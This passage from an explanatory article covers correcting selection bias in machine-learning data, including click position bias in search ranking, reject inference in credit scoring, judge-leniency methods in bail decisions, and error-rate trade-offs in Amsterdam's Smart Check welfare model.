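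The method performed well on two real systems. On a search engine for scientific papers, three rankers gave different positions to 93% of documents, and the estimates mostly fell within the margin of error of a swap experiment. On Google Drive's search, two rankers gave the same top five results for 75% of queries, which left much less usable data, but the estimates still came close to those from swaps. Raw click rates by rank were far off, because they mix the effects of position and relevance.

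These estimates describe one search engine and its users, and even there a single curve averages over people who read the page differently. Niu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, estimated examination separately for 5,168 users of a commercial search engine. Some groups looked mainly at the first result, others often read further down, and a few seemed to prefer positions in the middle.

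### Early successes

Joachims and colleagues first tested the correction on clicks they simulated with the examination model, using a public Yahoo dataset in which experts had judged the results. The simulated users had a 10% chance of examining the result at rank 10. As the number of clicks grew, the uncorrected ranker barely improved, while the corrected one kept improving and approached the performance of a ranker trained on the full set of expert judgements.

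The simulations also showed that with few clicks, extreme weights made the corrected ranker worse than the uncorrected one, though capping the weights helped. Underestimating small examination probabilities could also be damaging, while overestimating them did little harm. Because the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, these experiments could not test whether real people do.

The researchers also ran a live test with real users of a search engine for scientific articles. They collected 21 days of clicks, about 7,200 in all, and ran swaps for a further seven days. They then deployed the trained rankers and compared them by interleaving, which merges the results of two rankers into one list and counts which ranker's results get more clicks. The corrected ranker beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained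 on the same clicks without correction, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

This is good evidence that the correction helped on that site. But the site's existing ranker used weights set by hand, so it may have been easier to beat than a large commercial search engine's.

### The test on Baidu's data

In 2022, researchers released a much larger dataset from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. It contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks, along with expert judgements of about 397,000 query-document pairs for evaluation. The researchers tried four correction methods and found that, overall, none did significantly better than training on raw clicks.

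Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, checked this result and found several flaws in the original experiments:

- The inverse propensity method used position-bias values hardcoded from a software library, although it needs values estimated on Baidu's own users.
- More than 20% of the documents were placeholders. Some were a box listing what other people had searched for, and others had only a dash for a title.
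- Every ranker in the original comparison scored below a random ordering of the test documents.
- Most of the methods had been tested only in versions that score each document separately, which are often weaker than versions that compare documents with one another.

Any of these flaws could have hidden a real benefit. Hager and colleagues therefore removed the placeholders, estimated position bias from the data, and tuned six correction methods to compare with three uncorrected ones. They trained these rankers on about 1.8 million sessions and kept the expert judgements for the final evaluation. Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar curves, all showing a strong preference for the top of the page, so the data did contain a bias to correct.

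The table gives the results for the most successful set of input features, which came from a language model that Hager and colleagues trained on Baidu's clicks. The score, DCG@10, adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, with less weight for lower ranks. A random order scores 6.69. The rows differ in the training loss. A pointwise loss is calculated for each document separately, a listwise loss compares all the documents for a query, and LambdaRank gives more weight to the pairs of documents whose order most affects the ranking score.

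| Training loss | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 (three methods) |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 (two methods) |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 (one method) |

Correction changed the score by at most 0.11, sometimes for the worse. Without correction, changing the loss from pointwise to LambdaRank added 0.69. Features mattered even more. The uncorrected pointwise ranker scored 7.55 in the table, but only 6.11 with features from the language model that Baidu's researchers had released. Some of the small gains from correction were statistically significant, but a developer with limited time would have gained more by working on the loss and the features.

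Every corrected model that outputs click probabilities predicted clicks more accurately than its uncorrected counterpart, on all three sets of features. This makes sense, since position strongly affects clicks and the corrected models take it into account. But better click prediction did not lead to better rankings in the experts' judgement.

Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training language models from scratch, with large but inconsistent effects. One correction raised the pointwise model's score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30, worse than random. The best language model scored 8.48 with a listwise loss and no correction.

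BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores documents by the query words they contain. Surprisingly, it reached 9.54, higher than any model trained on clicks, including models that had the BM25 score as an input. Training on clicks had made the rankings worse by this measure.

Hager and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. Real users may behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows. The training clicks came from the top ten results, while the experts also judged documents from much further down. Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's existing ranker may have been too good to improve on easily. Experts and users may also disagree about what is relevant. Hager and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, and they limit their conclusions to this dataset.

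### Why position and relevance can be impossible to separate

One of the methods in the Baidu test was the two-tower model, which researchers have also described in use at Airbnb and Yandex. It consists of two parts, or towers, usually neural networks. One gives document d a relevance score γ_qd for query q, and the other gives rank k a position score θ_k. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a click probability:

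P(click) = σ(θ_k + γ_qd), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Developers train both towers together on clicks. When the search engine goes into use, they discard the position tower and rank results by relevance alone. The approach is attractive because the model estimates position bias as it trains, so it appears to need no separate swap experiment.

Other researchers had noticed that two-tower models got worse as the ranker that collected the clicks got better. The first part of the explanation in *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) is that some click logs don't contain enough information to separate the two scores.

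Suppose a search engine always shows document A at rank 1 and document B at rank 2. Users click A 50% of the time and B 20% of the time. The function σ turns log odds into probabilities, so the two sums must equal the log odds of these click rates, which are 0 for A and −1.39 for B. Only differences between scores matter for ranking, so we can set θ₁ to 0, which makes A's relevance score 0 as well. For B, the data then give a single equation, θ₂ + γ_B = −1.39, with two unknowns. Here are three of its solutions:

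| Position score at rank 2 (θ₂) | Relevance score of B (γ_B) | Predicted clicks on B at rank 2 | Predicted clicks on B at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| −1.39 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| −2.39 | 1 | 20% | 73% |

In the first row, position has no effect and B is less relevant than A. In the second, the documents are equally relevant and position explains the whole difference in clicks. In the third, B is more relevant than A, so the search engine should reverse their order. All three solutions fit the log perfectly, and more searches with the documents in the same order would not help to choose between them.

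The general proof uses the same idea. Pick any number Δ_k for each rank, add it to that rank's position score, and subtract it from the relevance score of every document shown there:

(θ_k + Δ_k) + (γ_qd − Δ_k) = θ_k + γ_qd

If every document appears at only one rank for a given query, each rank can have its own Δ_k without changing any predicted click probability. Infinitely many sets of scores then fit the clicks equally well, so the scores are not identifiable.

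Either of two conditions solves the problem. One is that some documents appear at more than one rank for the same query. Suppose the search engine sometimes shows A at rank 2 and users click it 40% of the time there. The log odds of 40% are −0.41, and A's relevance score is 0, so θ₂ must be −0.41. Moving A alone therefore also determines B's relevance score, which is −0.98, so users would click B about 27% of the time at rank 1. With more ranks, documents don't have to move between every pair of ranks, but their moves must link all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. If documents move between ranks 1 and 2 and between ranks 3 and 4, but never from one pair to the other, the scores of the two pairs cannot be compared.

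The other condition can be met even if every document stays at the same rank. Most two-tower models calculate relevance from features, such as how well the words of the query match the title. If the relevance model is continuous, documents with very similar features get similar scores. A large difference in clicks between such documents at different ranks must then come from position. In the example, if A and B had almost identical features, their relevance scores would be almost equal, and only the second row of the table would fit. As with swaps, these pairs of similar documents must link all the ranks. The result is approximate and becomes more accurate as the features become more alike.

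Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke confirmed both conditions in simulations. A model with a separate relevance score for each document recovered the true position bias only when the search engine sometimes shuffled its results. Models that used document features recovered it even when the order was fixed. Using features may work less well in practice, because documents with many features are rarely close on all of them, and deep neural networks can give very different scores to similar documents.

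### How a wrong model makes the bias worse

Performance declined gradually as the old ranker improved, which identifiability alone could not explain. The second part of the explanation is misspecification, meaning that a model cannot represent users' behaviour correctly.

Training adjusts each position score until the model's errors at that rank average to zero, with each document weighted by how often the old ranker showed it there. These weights make no difference if the model can match every true click probability, because every error is then zero. Otherwise, they determine which errors count most, and the position scores shift to balance those errors.

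Suppose the old ranker favoured recent news articles, users prefer recent articles, and the new model has no information about dates. Articles near the top then get more clicks than their features predict. The model can fit these extra clicks by raising the position scores of the top ranks, which exaggerates position bias. It then overestimates the relevance of articles lower down because it overcorrects for their position.

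The simulations covered three kinds of misspecification. In one, the relevance model was linear but true relevance was not. In another, the new model had only 100 of the old ranker's 136 features. In the third, the old ranker sorted documents by expert labels, which the features cannot fully predict. In all three, the estimates of position bias got worse as the old ranker shuffled its results less often. The third set-up is common in research on this problem, so some of the decline earlier studies reported probably came from how they simulated the data. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke replaced the expert labels with a ranker trained on features, the effect became much smaller.

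They also propose a correction, which weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the old ranker would show that document at that rank. In the simulations, this removed the old ranker's influence if the ranker had shuffled its results at least some of the time. When the order was fixed, the weights had no effect because each document could appear at only one rank. The correction also did not remove the error caused by the misspecified model. Adding features can reduce that error, but it makes similar documents harder to find at different ranks, so fixing one problem may worsen the other.

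There is little evidence that either problem explains the Baidu result. The 2024 study considered a lack of identifiability unlikely, because its four estimates of position bias agreed. de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested two published fixes for the influence of a strong old ranker. They measured performance by nDCG@10, a version of the earlier score in which a perfect order gets 1. An uncorrected model scored 0.366 and an ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375. The two-tower model scored 0.369 with one fix and 0.366 with the other, so neither improved it.

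### Whether experts are the right judges

The same study trained another ranker on expert judgements. It scored 0.539, far above every model trained on clicks, although it had much less training data. Clicks may be a poor measure of relevance even after correction. Alternatively, experts and users may want different things, in which case a ranker that serves users well could score badly against expert judgements.

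The second possibility is worth taking seriously. Joachims and colleagues point out that an expert has to guess what people meant by a query, whereas the person who typed it knows. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and an expert can only estimate how many want each. On this view, the live test on the scientific search engine is better evidence because users chose between the rankers themselves.

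Research on newer kinds of labels gives the objection some support, since clicks seem to contain useful information that a judgement based on the text alone can miss. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on relevance labels from a large language model. The click-trained rankers did better on common queries, and the label-trained rankers did better on rarer ones. Further analysis suggested that clicks carry information about a page's quality and authority, while the language model's labels better capture whether the page matches the query. Combining clicks and labels improved results for both common and rare queries.

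However, disagreement between experts and users may not explain the whole gap. De Haan and Hager found that the expert-trained ranker had its largest advantage on queries that Baidu's own ranker seemed to handle badly. On those queries, users may never have seen the best documents. If so, the problem is a lack of overlap, which reweighting the clicks cannot solve.

A newer correction has also done well when tested against Baidu's expert judgements. In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) first predict each document's old rank from its features. The difference between the actual and predicted ranks reflects influences on position that the features do not explain. They multiply this difference by the features, add the products as extra inputs when training on clicks, and set those inputs to zero when the ranker is in use. The method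 raised nDCG@10 from 0.415 without correction to 0.553 with a neural network, and from 0.454 to 0.525 with a ranker built from decision trees.

Older corrections had mixed results in the same comparison. Two raised the neural network's score above 0.5, but three others reached only 0.434 to 0.442. One designed for decision trees scored slightly below the uncorrected version.

These gains are much larger than any that Hager and colleagues found from correction with fixed features, so Baidu's data do not rule out a useful correction. But the new method requires the old ranker's unexplained variation to be larger for some kinds of document than for others, which Islam and colleagues confirmed on three public benchmarks but not on Baidu's data. They also used expert judgements to choose the settings of every ranker in the Baidu comparison, while Hager and colleagues used clicks. Islam and colleagues'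 method still performed well when they chose settings from clicks alone, but those clicks were simulated.

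## Loans and bail: outcomes seen only for people who were approved

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only by lending to them, and a court finds out how defendants behave on release only by releasing them. A search engine has some evidence about results it ranked too low, because even those near the bottom of the page get an occasional click, but a lender has none about the people it refuses. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call data like the lender's and the court's selectively labelled, because an earlier human decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. A welfare office that knows of errors only in the files it chose to investigate has the same problem.

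The earlier decision-maker was usually trying to predict the same outcome as the new model. Loan officers refuse people who seem unlikely to repay, and they may rely on information that isn't in the file. When they do, refused applicants are worse risks than approved applicants with identical files, so inclusion in the data depends on the outcome even after the model accounts for every recorded input.

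Court records can also hide missing outcomes. When a judge refuses bail, the defendant stays in jail until trial, and guards bring them to hearings. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains, the recorded appearance results from the detention and does not show whether the defendant would have come voluntarily. A model trained on those records could rate defendants who were refused bail as the most likely to appear.

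### How much the approved cases can show

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 35 of the 700 borrowers (5%) default. If r is the default rate that the 300 refused applicants would have had, the rate for all applicants is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × r

The lender has no data on r, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The default rate for all applicants is therefore between 3.5% and 33.5%. The width of this range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of applicants the lender refused. A million applications would give the same range if the lender approved 70% of them.

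The range is widest for the people the lender knows least about. If it approves only a tenth of applicants with a history of unpaid debts, and 5% of those approved default, the default rate for all applicants with such a history lies between 0.5% and 90.5%.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the rate for all applicants is at least 5%. If refused applicants are at most four times as risky, the rate is at most 9.5%. Statisticians call this partial identification, which means finding every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The three corrections below are meant to produce a single estimate instead of a range, and each needs a stronger assumption.

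### Modelling approval and repayment together

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 that models the decision and the outcome together. It is easiest to follow for a numerical outcome y, such as the percentage of a loan that the lender loses. The two equations are

approved if zγ + u > 0

y = xβ + e

Here z contains the recorded facts that influence approval, x contains those that influence the loss, and γ and β are coefficients to estimate. The term u covers unrecorded reasons for approval, such as a good impression at an interview, and e covers unrecorded causes of loss. If people who make a good impression are more reliable, u and e are negatively correlated, and the lender loses less on approved applicants than it would predict from their files.

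Heckman's method assumes that u and e jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The average loss among approved applicants with a given file is then

xβ + ρσ · λ, where λ = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ measures how much e varies, φ is the height of the normal curve, and Φ(zγ) is the probability of approval. The ratio λ is the average value of u among approved applicants with that file. It is 0.20 for applicants who had a 90% chance of approval, 0.80 for a 50% chance and 1.75 for a 10% chance. Someone approved despite a 10% chance probably had a lot in their favour that the file does not show.

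The lender has everyone's application, so it first fits the approval equation to all applicants and calculates λ for each approved person. It then fits the loss equation to the approved applicants, with λ as an extra input, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict losses for new applicants, it uses xβ alone. Islam and colleagues' correction for search rankings similarly adds an input during training and drops it when the model is in use.

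Suppose the estimate of ρσ is −4 percentage points, and the lender lost an average of 5% on loans to approved applicants who had a 10% chance of approval. Their hidden advantages lowered that loss by 4 × 1.75 = 7 points, so the average loss would be 12% if everyone with the same file were approved. For a file with a 90% chance of approval and the same observed loss, the correction adds only 0.8 points.

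The lender never observes the losses of refused applicants, so it cannot use their records to confirm the assumed normal distribution. The bounds leave a wide range of possible values, and assuming that distribution narrows the range to a single value.

In practice, the method also needs a variable that affects approval but not the outcome. If x and z contain the same facts, λ is a function of x alone and is close to a straight line over much of its range, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the other inputs. The strictness of the loan officer who happened to handle the application could serve as the extra variable. An applicant's own details rarely include one, because lenders ask for those details to predict repayment.

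For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, statisticians use a related model, the bivariate probit. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, work out when it can help a lender. The model can help only if something outside the recorded approval variables influenced approval, as when staff override the computer's recommendation. That influence must also affect default and be missing from the new model's inputs. If the lender always followed its scoring rule exactly, there were no unrecorded reasons for approval and the method has nothing to correct, even if the old rule used a variable that the new model lacks.

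### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders more often use reject inference, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019) describes as assigning labels to the rejected applicants. The simplest version labels them all as defaulters. Another version, extrapolation, trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones, and then trains a new model on both groups.

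Extrapolation is circular because it guesses refused applicants' outcomes from approved applicants' data. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) points out that if the same relationship holds for both groups, the new model will be almost the same as the old one. It will also look more certain than it should, because the calculation treats guesses as observations. If the relationship differs, the guesses are biased.

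Parcelling allows refused applicants to have a different default rate from approved applicants with the same scores. Suppose 100 refused applicants have scores at which 20% of approved applicants defaulted. A lender that believes refused applicants are one and a half times as risky labels 30 of them, picked at random, as defaulters. The result depends on that multiplier, which the lender has to get from outside its own loan records.

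Crook and Banasik also count reweighting as reject inference, and describe it as perhaps the most common form. Reweighting is importance weighting based on each applicant's estimated chance of approval. It assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same chance of approval would default at the same rate. This can fail if the old approval rule used a variable that the new model does not include.

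Some lenders ask a credit bureau how applicants they refused repaid loans from other companies. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which this information brought the estimated share of bad cases considerably closer to the truth. But the bureau has no outcomes for applicants whom every lender refused.

A more selective method is bias-aware self-learning, from Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. It has four stages:

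1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares refused applicants with approved ones. The method drops the refused applicants who differ most, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information.
2. A logistic regression scores a random sample of the rest. The method labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, and labels more of them as bad than as good.
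3. A stronger model, built from many decision trees, trains on the approved applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The second and third stages repeat until the stronger model stops improving on a test set that includes refused applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues aim only to reduce the bias. In their experiments, labelling a small, carefully chosen set of refused applicants improved predictions, while labelling all refused applicants added so many wrong labels that the model got worse.

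### Tests against random approvals

A lender can test whether these corrections work by approving some applicants regardless of their score. Few lenders do this, because many of the loans will not be repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues note that most studies of reject inference have tested their methods on approved applicants, a sample with the same bias as the training data.

Crook and Banasik had an unusually complete sample from a British lender that accepted almost everyone who applied for part of 1997 and recorded whom it would normally have refused. They could therefore train one model on the normally approved applicants and another on all applicants, then test both on 4,069 people who represented all applicants.

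The model trained on 5,413 approved applicants had an AUC of 0.782, and the one trained on 8,139 applicants, including those the lender would normally have rejected, had 0.784, so even a perfect correction could have raised the AUC by only about 0.002. Reweighting lowered it to 0.777. Banasik and Crook later suggested that there was little room for improvement because the approved group already included many bad borrowers to learn from. The lender normally approved about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out to be bad borrowers. When the researchers simulated stricter approval rules on the same data, they found modest room for improvement, but the bivariate probit achieved only a little of that improvement.

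Kozodoi and colleagues tested more methods at Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and employed three of the study's researchers. The data had 2,409 features for each application. Of 39,579 approved borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. The lender had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, of whom 66% fell that far behind. The researchers kept this random sample for testing.

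The last column of the table shows the share of loans that would be bad if the lender approved only the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
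| Labels based on credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the corrections made little difference, and two made the model much worse. The best one prevented only about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Kozodoi and colleagues call reject inference a hard problem with modest potential, which fits their results.

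This dataset probably contains only some of the refused applications. It has 18,047 of them, alongside 39,579 approved ones. If these were the complete record, the bad rate for all applicants could not exceed 58%, even if every refused applicant had gone bad, yet the rate in the random sample was 66%. By these counts, Monedo approved 69% of applicants, while Kozodoi and colleagues put its historical approval rate at 20% to 40%. If refused applications are missing, reweighting may have been at a disadvantage, because its weights depend on the ratio of refused to approved applicants.

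Simulations in the same study suggest that the best method depends on how the lender made its decisions. Self-learning helped most when the lender approved few applicants. The Heckman model predicted badly when approvals followed a scoring rule, and it did better than self-learning only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the rule's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which may explain why the bivariate probit did poorly. A Heckman model might work better for a bank where staff often overrule the computer, but the bank cannot tell from its loan records alone how strongly those overrides depended on unrecorded signs of risk.

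Biased data harmed testing more than training. In the British data, the model trained on approved applicants classified 76.2% of approved applicants correctly, but only 70.8% of all applicants. At Monedo, a model's AUC measured on approved applicants was typically off by 0.12, more than six times the largest gain from any correction in the table. Reweighting the test cases did not reduce this error.

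As an alternative, Kozodoi and colleagues put the refused applicants back into the test set. They randomly label each one as defaulting or repaying, using the probability of default from an existing scoring model, and calculate the performance measure. They repeat this many times and average the results. This cut the typical error in the AUC to 0.01. The scoring model is itself biased, but in simulations even poor probabilities gave better estimates than leaving the refused applicants out. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better testing could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, by helping a lender choose how many applicants to approve, compared with up to 2.1 cents from self-learning.

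Random approvals can also improve training. If a lender uses a lottery to approve 3% of the people it would otherwise refuse, it knows their exact chance of inclusion. Importance weighting can then count each approved person as about 33 people, with no assumption about why the lender refused the others. The lender loses money on the loans that go bad, which at Monedo were about 1,300 of the 1,967.

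### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts sometimes have the variable that lenders lack. When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so a defendant's chance of release depends partly on which judge hears the case. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in leniency in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes.

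Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, and 120 fail to return. To test a model against the strict judge, a researcher starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. This leaves 700 people, all with known outcomes. If 90 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

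The method can only make the lenient judge's decisions stricter. It cannot show what would have happened if the model had released any of the 100 people whom that judge jailed, so it cannot test release rates above 90%. The model also benefits from those 100 decisions, which the judge may have based partly on things that were visible in court but were not in the file.

Random assignment also narrows the bounds. The share of all defendants who would fail to return if released lies between 12% and 42% based on the strict judge's cases, and between 18% and 28% based on the lenient judge's. Since both judges see the same kinds of people, the narrower range applies to both. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and develops a more formal approach that treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable,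 which changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Heckman's method needs a variable with the same property.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated using a model's predictions to decide who went to jail before trial. The simulation showed that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

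These estimates require more assumptions than contraction does, because a new ranking of all defendants would free some people whom judges had jailed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains that Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran simulations under several assumptions about the judges' unrecorded reasons. It also helped that the law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, judges also weigh retribution and deterrence, so a model that predicts crime better would not necessarily make better decisions.

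Without random assignment of cases to judges, contraction can make a useless model look good. Suppose the lenient judge mostly handles minor charges, and only 90 of the 900 people released fail to return. A model that picks 200 of them to jail at random would leave 700 defendants, of whom about 70 failed to return. It would appear to beat the strict judge's 120, but only because the two judges had different cases. If their cases had been similar, the same model would have left about 140 failures and done worse than the strict judge.

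This rules out the method for much of lending. An automated lender applies one rule to everyone, so it has no lenient officer to compare with a strict one. Human loan officers differ, but applicants may choose their branch, and a bank may send difficult cases to senior staff. Even random assignment is not enough if decision-makers affect outcomes in ways other than approval or release. If a lenient judge also orders close supervision, the supervision may reduce the number of defendants who fail to return.

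### Cases that nobody approves

Comparing judges cannot show how defendants whom every judge would jail would behave if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some of them may be legally ineligible for bail. Overlap then fails, and no reweighting of the released defendants can represent them. The paper's method fills in a bad outcome for any case that several decision-makers would consistently refuse. This assumes that experts who agree are right, so a prejudice they all share would enter the training labels.

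Doctors face the problem when they decide whether to continue life support for a patient in a coma. If they expect no recovery and withdraw support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains why the usual corrections are hard to justify here. Whether the outcome becomes known depends on the doctors' prognosis, which the model is supposed to improve, and perhaps on unrecorded signs at the bedside. Doctors could not ethically withdraw or continue life support at random to collect the missing outcomes.

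*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) argues that the same problem occurs in drug development. Models that predict toxicity learn from compounds that passed earlier rounds of selection. Chemists had already discarded others because of a suspicious structure or an early warning sign, usually before anyone measured the outcome these models predict. Generative AI now proposes compounds similar to the discarded ones, and the toxicity model has to assess them with little or no relevant data. Its measured accuracy stays the same because the test compounds passed the same selection as the training compounds.

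Dunn and Beltran distinguish among a model's error on compounds with known outcomes, its error on all the compounds chemists once proposed, and its error on the compounds it will be applied to in future. Old records alone cannot determine how much these errors differ. If a safety rule always kept a type of compound out of testing, reporting a range may be more honest than reporting a poorly supported estimate.

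Missing results are also harder to interpret for compounds than for loans. A lender usually refuses people because it expects them to default, but a company may abandon a compound because it was too weak, too hard to make or commercially unattractive. Labelling all abandoned compounds as toxic would repeat the mistake of labelling all refused applicants as bad, the approach that gave the worst result at Monedo. Dunn and Beltran propose tracing why each type of compound dropped out, then either gathering new evidence or limiting the decisions that depend on the model. They use liver damage and dangerous heart rhythms as examples. Companies have one advantage over courts and hospitals because they can make some of the compounds they used to discard and test them in human cells.

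## Amsterdam's welfare check: reweighted data and a bias that reversed

A welfare office can investigate any application it receives, so it can collect missing outcomes more easily than a court or a lender. Amsterdam made some use of this by having investigators check the applications its model flagged before the model affected real applicants. The city compared the model's mistakes across groups and found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than non-migrants. Reweighting the training data almost eliminated the gap, but when the city put the corrected model into use, it wrongly flagged non-migrants more often.

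The city designed the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first step in screening benefit applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

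Most of the published figures come from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that asked for the model's code and documents in 2023. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

### Training on past investigations

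Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, similar to the additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, so staff could see how each input affected the score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

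The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data had selective labels. The label, "investigation-worthy", was a proxy that depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted it was open to interpretation. If staff had wrongly suspected one group more often than another, the model could learn the same bias.

More than half of the cases used to train the model had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The true error rate may differ from 7%, because caseworkers miss some errors and flag some people who have made none.

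### The first test

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city called this stage the pre-pilot. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
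| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The gap was wider between applicants with non-Western and Western nationalities, and the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag the non-Western group. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

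The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

### Why the measures disagree

The table also gives enough information to calculate each group's base rate, the share of applicants who needed investigation according to the labels. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those who needed no investigation. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so their base rate was 59.7%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47.0% for Dutch applicants.

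Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that connects a group's base rate p to its error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really needed investigation, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any model that makes yes-or-no predictions.

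The first factor, p/(1 − p), is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. If the city made the PPV and the false negative rate equal in both groups, the other two factors would be equal too, so the false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. In general, if base rates differ, a model cannot have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at once, except in extreme cases, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

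Chouldechova was examining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reporters had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the ratings had equal predictive value.

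A parallel theorem covers risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 30% means that 30% of people with that score have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

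A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the conflict by requiring only the scores to be accurate within each group and only the yes-or-no decisions made from them to have equal error rates.

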